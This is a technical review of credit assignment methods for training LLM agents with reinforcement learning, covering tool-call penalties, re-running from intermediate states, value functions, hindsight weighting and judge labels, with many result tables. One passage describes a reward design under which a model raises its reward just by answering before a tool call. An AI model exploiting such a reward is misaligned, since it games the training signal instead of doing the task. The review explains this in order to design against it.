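The results below compare OTC-PO with training on outcomes alone. One of the tests, Natural Questions, contains real search queries.

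| Model and algorithm | Test | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, OTC-PO | Calls, outcome only | Calls, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 2WikiMultihopQA | 34.0% | 31.1% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
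| 1.5B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 36.7% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter PPO model lost almost no accuracy while making about two thirds fewer searches, so most of its original searches were unnecessary. The new reward may not explain the whole drop in searches, because the researchers also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when it needed to. They did not change the prompt for the mathematics tasks, where tool calls still fell by at least half.

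*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OTC-PO lowers accuracy by as much as 14.2 percent. That figure may be the relative size of a fall from 23.3 to 20.0 percent on the AIME, a difference of one question out of 30. The losses on the larger search tests are better evidence that the penalty on tool calls can remove useful ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the 7-billion-parameter GRPO model averaged less than one search per question and scored 31.1 percent. The PPO version averaged 1.9 searches and scored 36.3 percent, although the difference in algorithm may explain part of that gap.

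The formula can discourage a useful search. Suppose an agent is right 80 percent of the time from memory and 90 percent after one search. Once it has answered from memory, its expected reward is 0.80 without the search and 0.87 × 0.90 = 0.78 with it, so training favors skipping the search. Searching would earn more only if it raised the success rate above 92 percent. With the tool-overuse study's penalty of 0.05 per call, searching would still have earned the higher expected reward.

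Wang and colleagues argue theoretically that their reward preserves accuracy, but their argument concerns an ideal optimum at which the model answers every question correctly, so penalizing calls cannot reduce accuracy. When a model still makes mistakes, there is a tradeoff between accuracy and fewer calls, and the size of the penalty determines how much accuracy is lost in return for fewer calls.

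It is hard to choose how heavily to penalize tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that aggressive penalties can destabilize training and reduce final performance. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that OTC-PO's target number of calls shifts as the policy changes, and that changing the balance between calls and accuracy requires retraining the model. The penalty also depends only on the number of calls in an attempt, so it penalizes a decisive search as much as one the agent ignores.

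## Can a step's usefulness be measured by re-running from the same point?

Unlike a penalty on the number of calls, re-running an attempt from just before a search can show whether the agent needed that search. But measuring a small effect for a single step takes hundreds of continuations, so training methods use much rougher estimates and rely on the errors averaging out over many steps.

The direct method follows the definition of contextual utility:

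1. Restore the history before the step, including the state of any tools.
2. Take the step and let the policy finish the attempt n times.
3. Restore the same history, take the alternative, and let the policy finish another n times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

### What it costs

If both success rates are close to p, the standard error of the difference is about

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

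Suppose the success rate is about 0.75 and the step's utility is 0.05. With 600 continuations per branch, the standard error is 0.025, so the utility is two standard errors from zero. With 16 per branch, the standard error is about 0.15, and the estimate could easily fall between −0.25 and +0.35.

Large effects take far fewer continuations to detect. If a search raises the chance of success from 30 to 90 percent, four continuations per branch put the expected difference two standard errors from zero. If it adds only one percentage point to a 75 percent chance, each branch needs about 15,000 continuations to reach the same threshold.

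Re-running takes more tokens when attempts are long. In the software-engineering set-up with 131,000 tokens per attempt, a continuation from the halfway point would take about 65,000 tokens. Testing one step there with 600 continuations on each of the two branches would take about 79 million. This is why some researchers estimate a step's usefulness without re-running.

### Sampling from intermediate points

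*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) applied re-running to training language models on mathematics problems. The history is easy to restore here because it is only text, which the program can feed back to the model.

At the boundary between each pair of steps, the policy writes K new continuations, nine by default. Their average reward, V̂, estimates the chance of success from that point. The credit for a step that leads from history h to h′ is

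V̂(h′) − V̂(h)

Every token in the step gets this credit. The program uses the extra continuations only to compute V̂, not for training. Each V̂ is used to calculate the credit of two steps, so an overestimate raises the credit of the step before it and lowers the credit of the step after it by the same amount.

Nine continuations are too few to measure any single step's usefulness reliably. If a step raises the chance of success from 75 to 80 percent, the estimate has the wrong sign about 30 percent of the time. The estimate still improves on uniform credit, which gives every step the attempt's final reward minus the expected reward. At a success rate of 75 percent, the credit for a useless step has a standard deviation of about 0.20 with the estimate and 0.43 with uniform credit.

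Kazemnejad and colleagues compared this method with PPO, which uses a second network to predict V. They ran 256 continuations from each point to get a reference value. Even late in training, the network's predictions came within 0.05 of the reference only 65 percent of the time, while estimates from nine continuations did so 70 to 90 percent of the time. For most of training, the network was also little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

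Better estimates also made training faster. Each training iteration took up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model needed about 9 times fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy and reached it in about a third of the time, while the larger one needed about 2.8 times fewer and took about two thirds of the time. VinePPO also ended with higher accuracy than GRPO on both mathematics tests. Nine continuations worked better than three or one.

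Most of the measured steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. They may still have been essential, because V̂(h) already includes the benefit of the step that the policy usually writes next.

### Steps that start from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) avoids the extra continuations. Its method, GiGPO, searches the attempts already in a training group for moments when the environment was in the same state, then compares the actions that followed. As *State2State* (2026) sets out, each action's credit is

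attempt's advantage + ω × step's advantage

where ω sets the weight of the second part. The step's advantage is the return that followed the action, minus the mean for all actions taken from that state, divided by their standard deviation, according to *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026).

Suppose four of eight attempts at a household task reach the same state in the kitchen. Two open the fridge and both succeed. The other two open a drawer, and one succeeds. The mean return is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so opening the fridge has an average step advantage of +0.58 and opening the drawer has one of −0.58. With only two attempts per action, this difference could easily be luck. If a state occurs only once, there is no other step from it to compare, so only the attempt's overall advantage applies.

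Two runs can also reach the same environment state through different histories. In Ding and colleagues' household test, unreasonable actions in the visible history made the agent less likely to succeed, even though the house was in the same state. GiGPO would treat the situations with and without those actions as equivalent, so it could credit or blame the next action for a difference that an earlier action caused.

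The grouping still seems to capture useful information, since Ding and colleagues' labels for reasonable actions helped GiGPO much less than they helped GRPO. However, GiGPO also had less room to improve.

### The choice of alternative

Suppose the river agent succeeds 90 percent of the time if it searches, 70 percent if it answers directly, and never if it gives up. It currently searches 95 percent of the time and otherwise answers directly. The utility of the search depends on the alternative:

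| Alternative | Success rate with the alternative | Utility of searching |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| The policy's usual behavior | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Giving up | 0 | +0.90 |

VinePPO compares a step with the policy's usual behavior. *DeltaTrace* (2026) states the general rule that if the alternative to a step is sampled from the policy, the average difference between the two equals the ordinary advantage.

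All three choices produce the same average training update. The alternative's success rate doesn't depend on which action the agent takes, so it cancels out of the average, just as GRPO's baseline does. Re-running therefore makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. It stops luck from reinforcing a useless search, but making the agent stop searching still requires a penalty for each search or some other incentive.

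The cancellation fails if the alternative depends on the action. Suppose the training program compares searching with answering directly, but compares answering directly with giving up. Searching then gets a credit of +0.2 and answering directly gets +0.7, so training favors the worse action. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, prevent this by choosing the alternative based only on what came before the decision. They prove that the average update then matches the true gradient for the policy that collected the attempts.

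Re-running can also test actions that the policy rarely takes. *LatentHarness* (2026) trained a model to choose between hidden actions, such as computing further or reading from memory. It found that credit from sampled attempts weakened as the policy settled on one action. Trying every action for one step avoided this and outperformed VinePPO's approach of running branches to completion, with a third of the training compute.

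### Replaying only some decisions

Meng and colleagues re-run only some of an agent's decisions and predict the value of the rest, which reduces the computation needed. Their agent answers questions by searching, reading passages and verifying claims. An attempt scores 1 only if both the answer and the full set of supporting passages are correct.

A predictor trained on earlier batches first gives each decision a provisional credit d. The program then selects some decisions to replay, each with a known probability q. It favors decisions whose predictions are uncertain, whose credit would strongly affect the update, and which are cheap to replay. For each one, it restores the tools twice and runs one branch with the agent's action and another with an alternative. The difference in score, D, corrects the prediction:

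credit = d + (D − d)/q if replayed, and d otherwise

Suppose d is 0.1, D is 1 and q is 0.2. The decision gets a credit of 4.6 when the program replays it and 0.1 when it does not, so its average credit is 0.2 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1. The correction removes the predictor's systematic errors but occasionally produces a very large credit.

They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 100 million generated tokens, including those from replays. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly and with complete evidence.

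| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replays | 51.8 | 31.0 | 50.4 |
| Replays used to fit a score, without the correction | 52.5 | 33.0 | 50.4 |
| C3, an earlier method that also re-runs from shared histories | 55.8 | 35.9 | 52.4 |
| Replays with the correction | 56.7 | 36.8 | 52.2 |

The results support re-running more strongly than they support this correction, since C3 did almost as well. In a separate test, Meng and colleagues made a single update from the same replay records, once with the correction and once without. The correction added 0.12 points on HotpotQA and 0.36 on MuSiQue, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

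The trained agent also relied more on its evidence. When the researchers changed or removed facts in the passages, it responded correctly 69.4 percent of the time, versus 63.8 percent for the version without the correction. In one example, they deleted the passage that gave a museum founder's birthplace. The uncorrected version still named the city, while the corrected one answered that the evidence did not include it.

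Training with replays took 14 percent more computation than training without them for the same number of generated tokens. At the largest computing budget at which the methods could be compared on MuSiQue, C3 and replaying decisions at random both did better than the selective method. When 20 percent of the verifier's labels were corrupted, accuracy on MuSiQue fell to 30.2 percent, because replaying an attempt cannot correct a faulty score.

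The method also requires restoring the tools to exactly the same state. Meng and colleagues used a local search service and saved its index, counters and random-number generators. An agent that searches the live web may get different results the second time, and one that has sent an email cannot undo that.

### Corrections proposed by the model

Re-running from every step wastes effort on steps that were fine. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead has the model find the faulty step in a failed attempt, then returns to that point and samples several new continuations. This consistently did better than both GRPO and returning to random steps.

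*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also has the model write a replacement for the faulty step. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first error and proposes a single corrected step. The researchers discard any correction that contains the final answer.

They tested this on 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 128 attempts. They re-ran its attempts from around the first error:

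| Starting point | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the faulty step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the faulty step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After the proposed correction | 1.56% | 80 |

The measured harm of the faulty step depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with. It did almost no harm relative to what the policy would usually write next, because the policy would nearly always fail anyway, but it lowered the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points relative to the correction. VinePPO would therefore barely penalize this error, while a comparison with a good alternative shows what the model could have done better.

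The correction depends heavily on the reference solution. Without it, the success rate after a correction was only 0.17 percent. The reference may have revealed how to solve the problem, so the improvement does not show that the model can identify its own mistakes unaided.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the correct steps before each error, followed by the correction, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. Together, the two stages raised accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, by nearly 14 percent over the original model.

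This approach suits problems on which every attempt fails, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. At the start of training on one set of olympiad-level problems, every attempt failed in more than 80 percent of groups. The approach does not check successful attempts for spurious steps.

### Answers before and after a tool call

Feng and colleagues use a comparison that takes less computation for their image agents. The training program interrupts the attempt just before the tool call and makes the model answer immediately. It prompts for a second answer after the model has received the tool's result and reasoned about it. Each answer scores +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if the program cannot parse it. The call's value Δ is the second score minus the first.

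The value determines which parts of the attempt receive the ordinary GRPO advantage from the final answer:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Δ | Parts that receive the final answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +2 | All |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | The call and the reasoning after it |
| Right | Right | 0 | The reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | The reasoning before the call |

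The second row protects good reasoning that a misleading crop later undid, and the third withholds credit from redundant calls. The paper's formula and pseudocode disagree about the last two rows. In the pseudocode, everything except the call receives the advantage, including the reasoning after it.

A second advantage, with a weight of 0.15, comes from comparing Δ across the group. It applies to the whole attempt unless Δ is negative.

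The comparison differs from contextual utility in two ways. The model must answer immediately in the first branch but can reason further in the second, so a call can get credit for what the extra reasoning achieved. Each branch also produces only one answer, so Δ cannot show that a call raised the chance of success from, say, 60 to 80 percent. If an attempt contains several calls, they all share one Δ.

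On five tests, the full method averaged 72.0 percent. Giving the final answer's advantage to every token lowered this to 70.0 percent. Rewarding the sum of the two answer scores instead of their difference lowered it to 67.5 percent. With the sum, a model can increase its reward just by writing its answer before the call, because this raises both scores, and using the difference removes that incentive.

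The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 60.4 percent. Not all of the improvement over that score came from assigning credit differently, since the model first learned from supervised examples chosen because they required a tool. The trained model was also faster than the most accurate rival agent, taking 2.3 seconds per question on V* compared with 3.6. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer tool calls.

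### Paying a revision for its improvement

In some tasks, every intermediate result gets a score, so the training code can measure improvement without extra continuations. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, trained a model to reproduce images by writing programs in TikZ, a language for drawing figures. The model writes a program, sees the resulting picture or failure, and then revises the program. A program's score measures how closely its picture resembles the target, and is zero if the program fails to run.

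If the first program scores 0.6 and the revision scores 0.7, the revision gets 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the first program gets the final score of 0.7.

If the revision got 0.7 instead, handing back the first program unchanged would still earn 0.6. An empty revision of a good program could then earn more than a real improvement to a poor one. Take a group of two attempts and subtract the group's mean:

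| First score | Revised score | Advantage if paid the final score | Advantage if paid the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.10 | +0.15 |

The reward for empty revisions averages out over many groups, because the first score is already fixed when the model starts revising and so acts as a baseline. Subtracting that score mainly removes noise, but the noise was large. In 8,000 attempts, switching between the two rules changed the sign of the revision's advantage 37.2 percent of the time.

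The first program needs a different rule because it determines the first score. Suppose it were rewarded only for the improvement from that score to the final one. If the final score was 0.7, a first program scoring 0.6 would earn 0.1, but one scoring 0.2 would earn 0.5. The model would learn to write a bad first program, and averaging over many runs would not remove this bias.

Paying the first program its own score of 0.6 would avoid that problem but ignore how easy the program is to improve. Tian and colleagues tested this too:

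| First program paid | Revision paid | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | Improvement | Completed all 125 steps |
| Its own score | Improvement | Output became far too long from step 82 |
| Final score | Final score | Every program failed from step 26 |
| Its own score | Final score | Every program failed from step 26 |

Both early collapses occurred when the revision was rewarded with the final score, which fits with noise being the problem. But this is one small experiment, and Tian and colleagues caution that the instability may be specific to their set-up.

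After training with the recommended rule, 92.7 percent of first programs ran successfully on new images, compared with 88.3 percent after the same number of additional steps of ordinary GRPO. Each step with the rule also trained the model on a second program per attempt, so the rule may not explain the whole gain.

The revisions helped mainly when the first program was poor. They improved 76 percent of pictures that had scored below 0.4 but only 23 percent of those that had scored at least 0.7. They repaired 14 of the 69 programs that had failed to run and broke 13 that had worked.

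By the same logic, Feng and colleagues' second advantage has a weakness, because it rewards the reasoning before a tool call for the improvement after it. Suppose all eight attempts in a group end with the right answer. In seven, the model already had the answer before the call, so Δ is 0. In the eighth, it was wrong and the call corrected it, so Δ is 2. After weighting, every token in the eighth attempt gets +0.40 and every token in the others gets −0.06. Training therefore favors the only pre-call reasoning that had not found the answer. Applying this advantage only to the call and the tokens after it would remove the problem.

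### When either of two steps would do

Removing one step at a time can make two useful steps look worthless. Suppose the river agent makes two searches, and either one returns the length. It succeeds 90 percent of the time with one or both searches and 30 percent with neither. Removing either search alone doesn't change the success rate, so each has a utility of zero, but removing both lowers the rate by 60 points.

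Both zeros are correct, since each search is unnecessary as long as the agent makes the other. But two separate tests don't justify removing both searches. A program that shortens a finished attempt can avoid this mistake by removing one search, then testing the other without it. The order of the tests determines which search remains.

Gradual training partly corrects itself in the same way. If the agent starts to skip the second search in half its attempts, the first search becomes worth 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3. A large update based on old measurements could still discourage both searches before their new values are measured.

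Another option is to divide the joint effect between the steps. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be introduced. Each search adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if second, so each gets 0.3. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses this idea to redistribute rewards among actions in reinforcement learning more generally.

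Shapley values measure how much the searches contributed together, but they are a poor guide to whether the agent should make both. Rewarding each search with 0.3 would encourage the agent to keep making two when one is enough. Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because ten steps have 1,024 possible combinations and each would need its own set of continuations.

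## Can a step's usefulness be estimated without re-running?

A step's usefulness can be estimated without re-running, but every such method relies on a substitute for observing what would have happened without the step. The substitute may be a predicted chance of success, the step's probability given the outcome, the step's influence on the answer, or a judging model's rating. Most of these methods have raised accuracy in published comparisons, but each can credit some kinds of spurious step.

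### The change in predicted success

A value function, V, predicts the chance of success from any point in an attempt. As in VinePPO, a step that leads from history h to h′ gets the credit

V(h′) − V(h)

A trained predictor avoids VinePPO's extra continuations, but it has to be accurate, and PPO's value networks often aren't.

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, argue that an ordinary value function has too little information, because it has to infer both the right answer and how the policy is likely to continue from one unfinished attempt. Their method also gives the predictor other attempts at the same question, together with their rewards. The average of those rewards already estimates the chance of success at the start of an attempt.

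1. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes 32 attempts at each mathematics problem, and a verifier scores them.
2. A second model learns to predict an attempt's final reward from every point in it, given the other attempts and their rewards.
3. The researchers freeze this predictor and use it to compute V at every token of 1,024 new attempts.
4. PPO trains the policy, giving each token the change in V across that token.

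The predictor must not have access to the outcome of the attempt it is scoring. Otherwise V would be 1 throughout a successful attempt and 0 throughout a failed one, so no step would change it. When Manvi and colleagues trained a predictor with access to the outcome, it fitted its training data perfectly, but its predictions on new data had no correlation with those of a predictor trained without that access.

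PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much of the later change in V counts toward a token's credit. With λ = 1, the changes add up to the final reward minus V(h), so V is only a baseline. With λ = 0, each token gets only its own change. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME depended heavily on this choice:

| Value function | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| With other attempts as context | 16.6% | 29.3% |

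The untrained model scored 9.5 percent, and the model trained with GRPO scored 19.0 percent. An error in a baseline cancels on average because it is the same for every action. But with λ = 0, an action's credit depends on the predicted value V(h′), which differs between actions, so training reinforces actions whose value the predictor overestimates.

The predictor also learned from many earlier attempts that GRPO did not use. That data alone does not explain the gain, since fine-tuning the policy on successful attempts, including earlier ones, reached only 13.0 percent. However, Manvi and colleagues tested one small model in a single round of training with a frozen predictor. Over a longer run, the predictions would become outdated as the policy changed.

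The predictions are still imprecise. In the middle third of an attempt, the average squared error fell from 0.29 to 0.12, which means the predicted chance of success is typically off by about 0.35. Some of this error is noise in the reference values, which came from only eight continuations each. Predictions at neighboring tokens probably also share some of their error, which partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Even so, a step that changes the chance of success by 0.05 would be hard to detect.

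The same idea can improve reward models trained on human preferences. These usually learn to score only complete responses, so their scores partway through are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, added two penalties at each token k:

(rₖ − r_K)² and (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)²

Here rₖ is the score after token k and r_K is the final score. The penalties pull each score toward the final one and toward the next one. When given only the first halves of two responses, a 32-billion-parameter model picked the preferred response 88.9 percent of the time, up from 60.1 percent. Its accuracy on complete responses stayed about the same.

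As Nikulkov notes, these scores reflect the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. A mistake that the policy usually corrects barely lowers the score. This suits credit assignment, because such a mistake has little effect on success, but it makes the scores less useful for finding errors. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, an 8-billion-parameter version had an average F1 score of 44.9, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labeled steps.

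A value function can also fail to distinguish repetition from progress. *TRIAGE* (2026), which proposes a judge-based method, tested a simple value function for comparison. In the WebShop online store, the value function gave almost the same credit to a useful click and to a redundant repeat of that click. The success rate barely changed, from 70.1 percent with GRPO to 70.8 percent with the value function.

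One reason is that the repeated click leaves the page almost unchanged. The training target probably contributed too, because it discounted the final reward by 5 percent for each remaining step. In a successful attempt, the target rises from 0.86 with three steps left to 0.90 with two left, even if the step in between did nothing.

### How likely the step looks in hindsight

Another way to estimate a step's value is to compare how often it occurs in successful attempts with how often it occurs overall. By Bayes' rule,

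P(a | h, success) / π(a | h) = P(success | h, a) / P(success | h)

where π(a | h) is the probability that the policy takes step a. The ratio is above 1 when the step makes success more likely than the policy's usual behavior does. The step's contextual utility, compared with that usual behavior, is

P(success | h) × (ratio − 1)

Suppose an agent searches half the time and is right 90 percent of the time with a search and 30 percent without one. Its overall success rate is 60 percent, and 75 percent of its successful attempts include a search. The ratio of search frequency among successes to search frequency overall is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, so the utility is 0.6 × (1.5 − 1) = +0.3. Subtracting the overall success rate from the success rate with a search gives the same result, 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3.

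The hindsight probability is misleading without the denominator. If the river agent searches in 95 percent of its attempts and never reads the results, 95 percent of its successful attempts will include a search. That figure is high only because the agent nearly always searches, so the ratio is 1 and the utility is zero.

*GraphHCA* (2026) points out that the hindsight probability is hard to estimate in practice. Counting works poorly for actions written in ordinary language, because the same wording rarely recurs. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy itself to estimate the probability. Its method, HCAPO, adds the final state to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took.

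HCAPO divides this score by the average hindsight score in the same attempt, not by the action's original probability, so it doesn't correct for actions that were probable anyway. It still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in the ALFWorld household tasks to 91.4 percent, compared with 77.6 percent for GRPO. Attempts in WebShop also became shorter, averaging about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8.

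Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, restore the missing denominator:

1. The policy completes a group of attempts.
2. For each action, the training program computes the geometric mean of its token probabilities twice, first with the original prompt and then with a prompt that gives the final observation as the goal.
3. It divides the hindsight score by the original score, then divides the result by its average over the attempt. It limits the resulting weight, ρ, to between 0.8 and 1.2.
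4. It multiplies the discounted final reward by ρ and compares the product with those of other actions taken from a matching state, as GiGPO does.
5. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but changes negative results in successful attempts to zero.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 96.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.9 and 73.8 percent for GiGPO. A version that used the hindsight score without the denominator succeeded in 75.8 percent of WebShop tasks. Scoring the actions took about 8 percent of the training time.

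RELACE's lower discount factor may explain part of its gain over GiGPO. RELACE multiplies the final reward by 0.6 for each remaining step, compared with 0.95 in GiGPO. Finishing one step sooner therefore makes RELACE's discounted reward 1.67 times as large, whereas ρ can make one action's value at most 1.5 times another's. The published comparison does not separate the effect of the discount from that of ρ.

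RELACE's advantage over HCAPO is also less clear than it looks. For 7-billion-parameter models, Chakrabarti and Indurthi compare RELACE's 97.7 percent in ALFWorld with 91.4 percent for HCAPO, but Tan and colleagues report 96.9 percent for a version of HCAPO that, like RELACE, shares credit between neighboring steps.

The exact ratio would measure contextual utility, but RELACE's scores only approximate it, so a step can look more likely in hindsight without having helped. The hindsight prompt describes one particular final observation, not success in general. Suppose a customer wants a medium shirt in any color, and the agent selects gray. The final page shows a gray shirt, so the click on "gray" looks much more likely in hindsight, although any color would have satisfied the customer. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that their weights represent relevance, not causal contribution.

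RELACE also does little to discourage waste in successful attempts. It removes any negative correction, so a useless search keeps its full GRPO advantage, although more useful steps can receive extra credit. In failed attempts the final reward is zero, so multiplying it by ρ changes nothing.

### Influence on the answer

A training program can also measure whether a step changes the answer the model would give. Information gain is the increase in the probability of the correct answer over one turn:

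IG = P(correct answer | h′) − P(correct answer | h)

This measure resembles the change in a value function. But like Visual Evidence Gain, it is calculated as if the model answered immediately, so it can miss the usefulness of a search that finds only a promising lead. The probability can also rise for reasons unrelated to what a tool returned, as it did when DeepEyes received irrelevant crops.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, measure influence on whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. For each token t in the reasoning, the training program replaces the token with a blank one and recalculates the probabilities of the final answer. The token's influence is

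Iₜ = KL(P ‖ Pₜ)

where P is the original distribution over answers, Pₜ is the distribution after the replacement, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much they differ. The program rescales the influence scores so that they run from 0 to 1 within each attempt. It then reduces the credit of tokens below a threshold and increases the credit of the others, keeping the average weight at 1. Each token gets the GRPO advantage times its weight.

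This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics tests from 51.3 with GRPO to 53.7. Random token weights gave 51.1, so the gain depended on which tokens got the credit. Training took 4.2 times as long per token as GRPO. A faster version, which estimates influence from gradients, took 1.4 times as long and scored 53.2.

The faster version was sensitive to the threshold. When Li and colleagues reduced the credit of low-influence tokens without increasing the credit of others, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 85.2 percent, below GRPO's 90.5 percent.

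Li and colleagues show that replacing a token can change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(Iₜ/2). A token with almost no influence on the answer therefore has almost no effect on whether it is right. The reverse does not hold, as these three hypothetical tokens show:

| Effect of the token | Chance of the right answer without it | With it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises confidence in the right answer | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
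| Lowers confidence in the right answer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Replaces one likely wrong answer with another | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.46 |

The first two rows assume there is only one wrong answer. In the third, the model gives one wrong answer a probability of 0.90 and another 0.05, and the token swaps these probabilities. This token has by far the most influence but doesn't change the chance of a right answer.

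In the first row, a model that always chose its most probable answer would be right with or without the token. The token makes the model more confident without changing the result. The second row's token is harmful, but if the attempt succeeds anyway, that token gets the same extra credit as the first row's token, because influence measures the size of a token's effect but not its direction.

Another problem is that rescaling within each attempt always gives the most influential token a score of 1, even if none of the reasoning has much effect. When a model answers from memory, the reasoning it didn't use therefore still receives full credit, only divided differently among the tokens. Like deleting a sentence, replacing a token can also understate its importance if the model repeats the result later.

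### Labels from a judge

A judging model can read the history and recognize that an agent has already clicked a button. In *TRIAGE*, a judge assigns each action one of four roles, and each role has a fixed credit c:

| Role | Example | c |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Picking up the object the task requires | +1 |
| Useful exploration | Looking inside a container | +0.5 |
| No progress | Visiting an empty location | −0.1 |
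| Regression | Buying the wrong item or repeating an inspection | −0.5 |

The judge is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its input includes up to five steps before and after the action but not the final outcome. The action's credit is its GRPO advantage plus λc, where c is the judge's label and λ is now the label's weight, set to 0.4 for question answering and 0.2 for the other tasks. The training program then standardizes the credits across the batch.

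Suppose six of eight attempts succeed, giving each success an advantage of +0.58. Before standardization, a repeated click in a successful attempt gets 0.58 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.48, so training still reinforces it in that attempt. But if the repeat has no effect on success, the GRPO part averages out to zero over many attempts while the deduction of 0.1 remains, so the repeated click gradually becomes less common.

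The quality of the judge made a large difference:

| Training method for a 7-billion-parameter model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| Four roles | 87.5% | 77.2% |
| Four roles, no penalty for regression | 81.4% | 73.1% |
| One progress score from the same judge | 84.8% | 72.1% |
| Four roles, judge labels without reasoning first | 76.8% | 65.4% |

Most of the gain came from penalizing regressions. Training with a judge that did not reason first produced a worse agent than GRPO did. On a small hand-labeled sample, that judge's F1 score for finding regressions in successful attempts was 29 percent, compared with 86 percent when it reasoned. Using the judge also made each training step take about 1.9 times as long. Doubling the number of GRPO steps instead raised GRPO's success rates to 83.7 and 73.4 percent, still below those of the four-role method.

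Like the Tool-call Reward Model, the judge would probably reward the river agent's first search, even though the agent ignores the results. The search would likely count as useful exploration, which earns +0.2. Training might still favor answering directly, because a correct answer counts as decisive progress, which earns +0.4.

Judges can also replace the verifier entirely. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trains agents without giving the training program any information about whether the agents completed the task. GPT-5.4 writes criteria for each task after reading the instructions and the sampled attempts. It then marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible. An attempt's reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by their sum.

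To get a step's quality Q, the program takes the criteria that cite the step and computes the fraction that the attempt passed. The step's weight is Q if the attempt's advantage A is positive, and 1 − Q if A is negative. The program divides the attempt's total credit among its steps in proportion to these weights, regardless of the steps' length. If three equally long steps have qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, their advantages are 2A, A and 0 when A is positive, and 0, A and 2A when A is negative.

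A highly rated step therefore gets credit in good attempts and avoids penalties in bad ones, so it becomes more common even if its contextual utility is zero. For example, a search that rates highly under the criteria would become more frequent whether or not the agent needed it.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method completed 85.3 percent of 168 test tasks, compared with 82.1 percent when every step got the same credit and 80.0 percent for GRPO trained on the real test results. When they used one fixed set of criteria for all tasks, dividing credit among steps raised the completion rate by only 0.8 points, and lowered it by 1.1 points on a harder set of tasks. General criteria may not identify particular steps well enough.

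The judge cost $1,607 per 100 training steps. Letting the model judge itself reduced this to $316, with a success rate of 81.1 percent. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between training runs. They also caution that better task performance does not show that credit went to the right steps, and that checking this requires a separate audit.

### Remaining work

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTTG*, use a trained progress meter instead of a judge. The meter learns from recorded attempts by several models. At each point, it predicts whether the attempt will succeed and, if so, how many tokens the agent still has to write. A step's progress is

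Δ = c(h) − c(h′)

where c is the predicted number of remaining tokens, or a large constant if the meter predicts failure. In attempts with a positive advantage, steps with a positive Δ get most of the credit. In attempts with a negative advantage, steps with a negative Δ get most of the penalty. A small share is the same for every step, which limits the damage from bad predictions.

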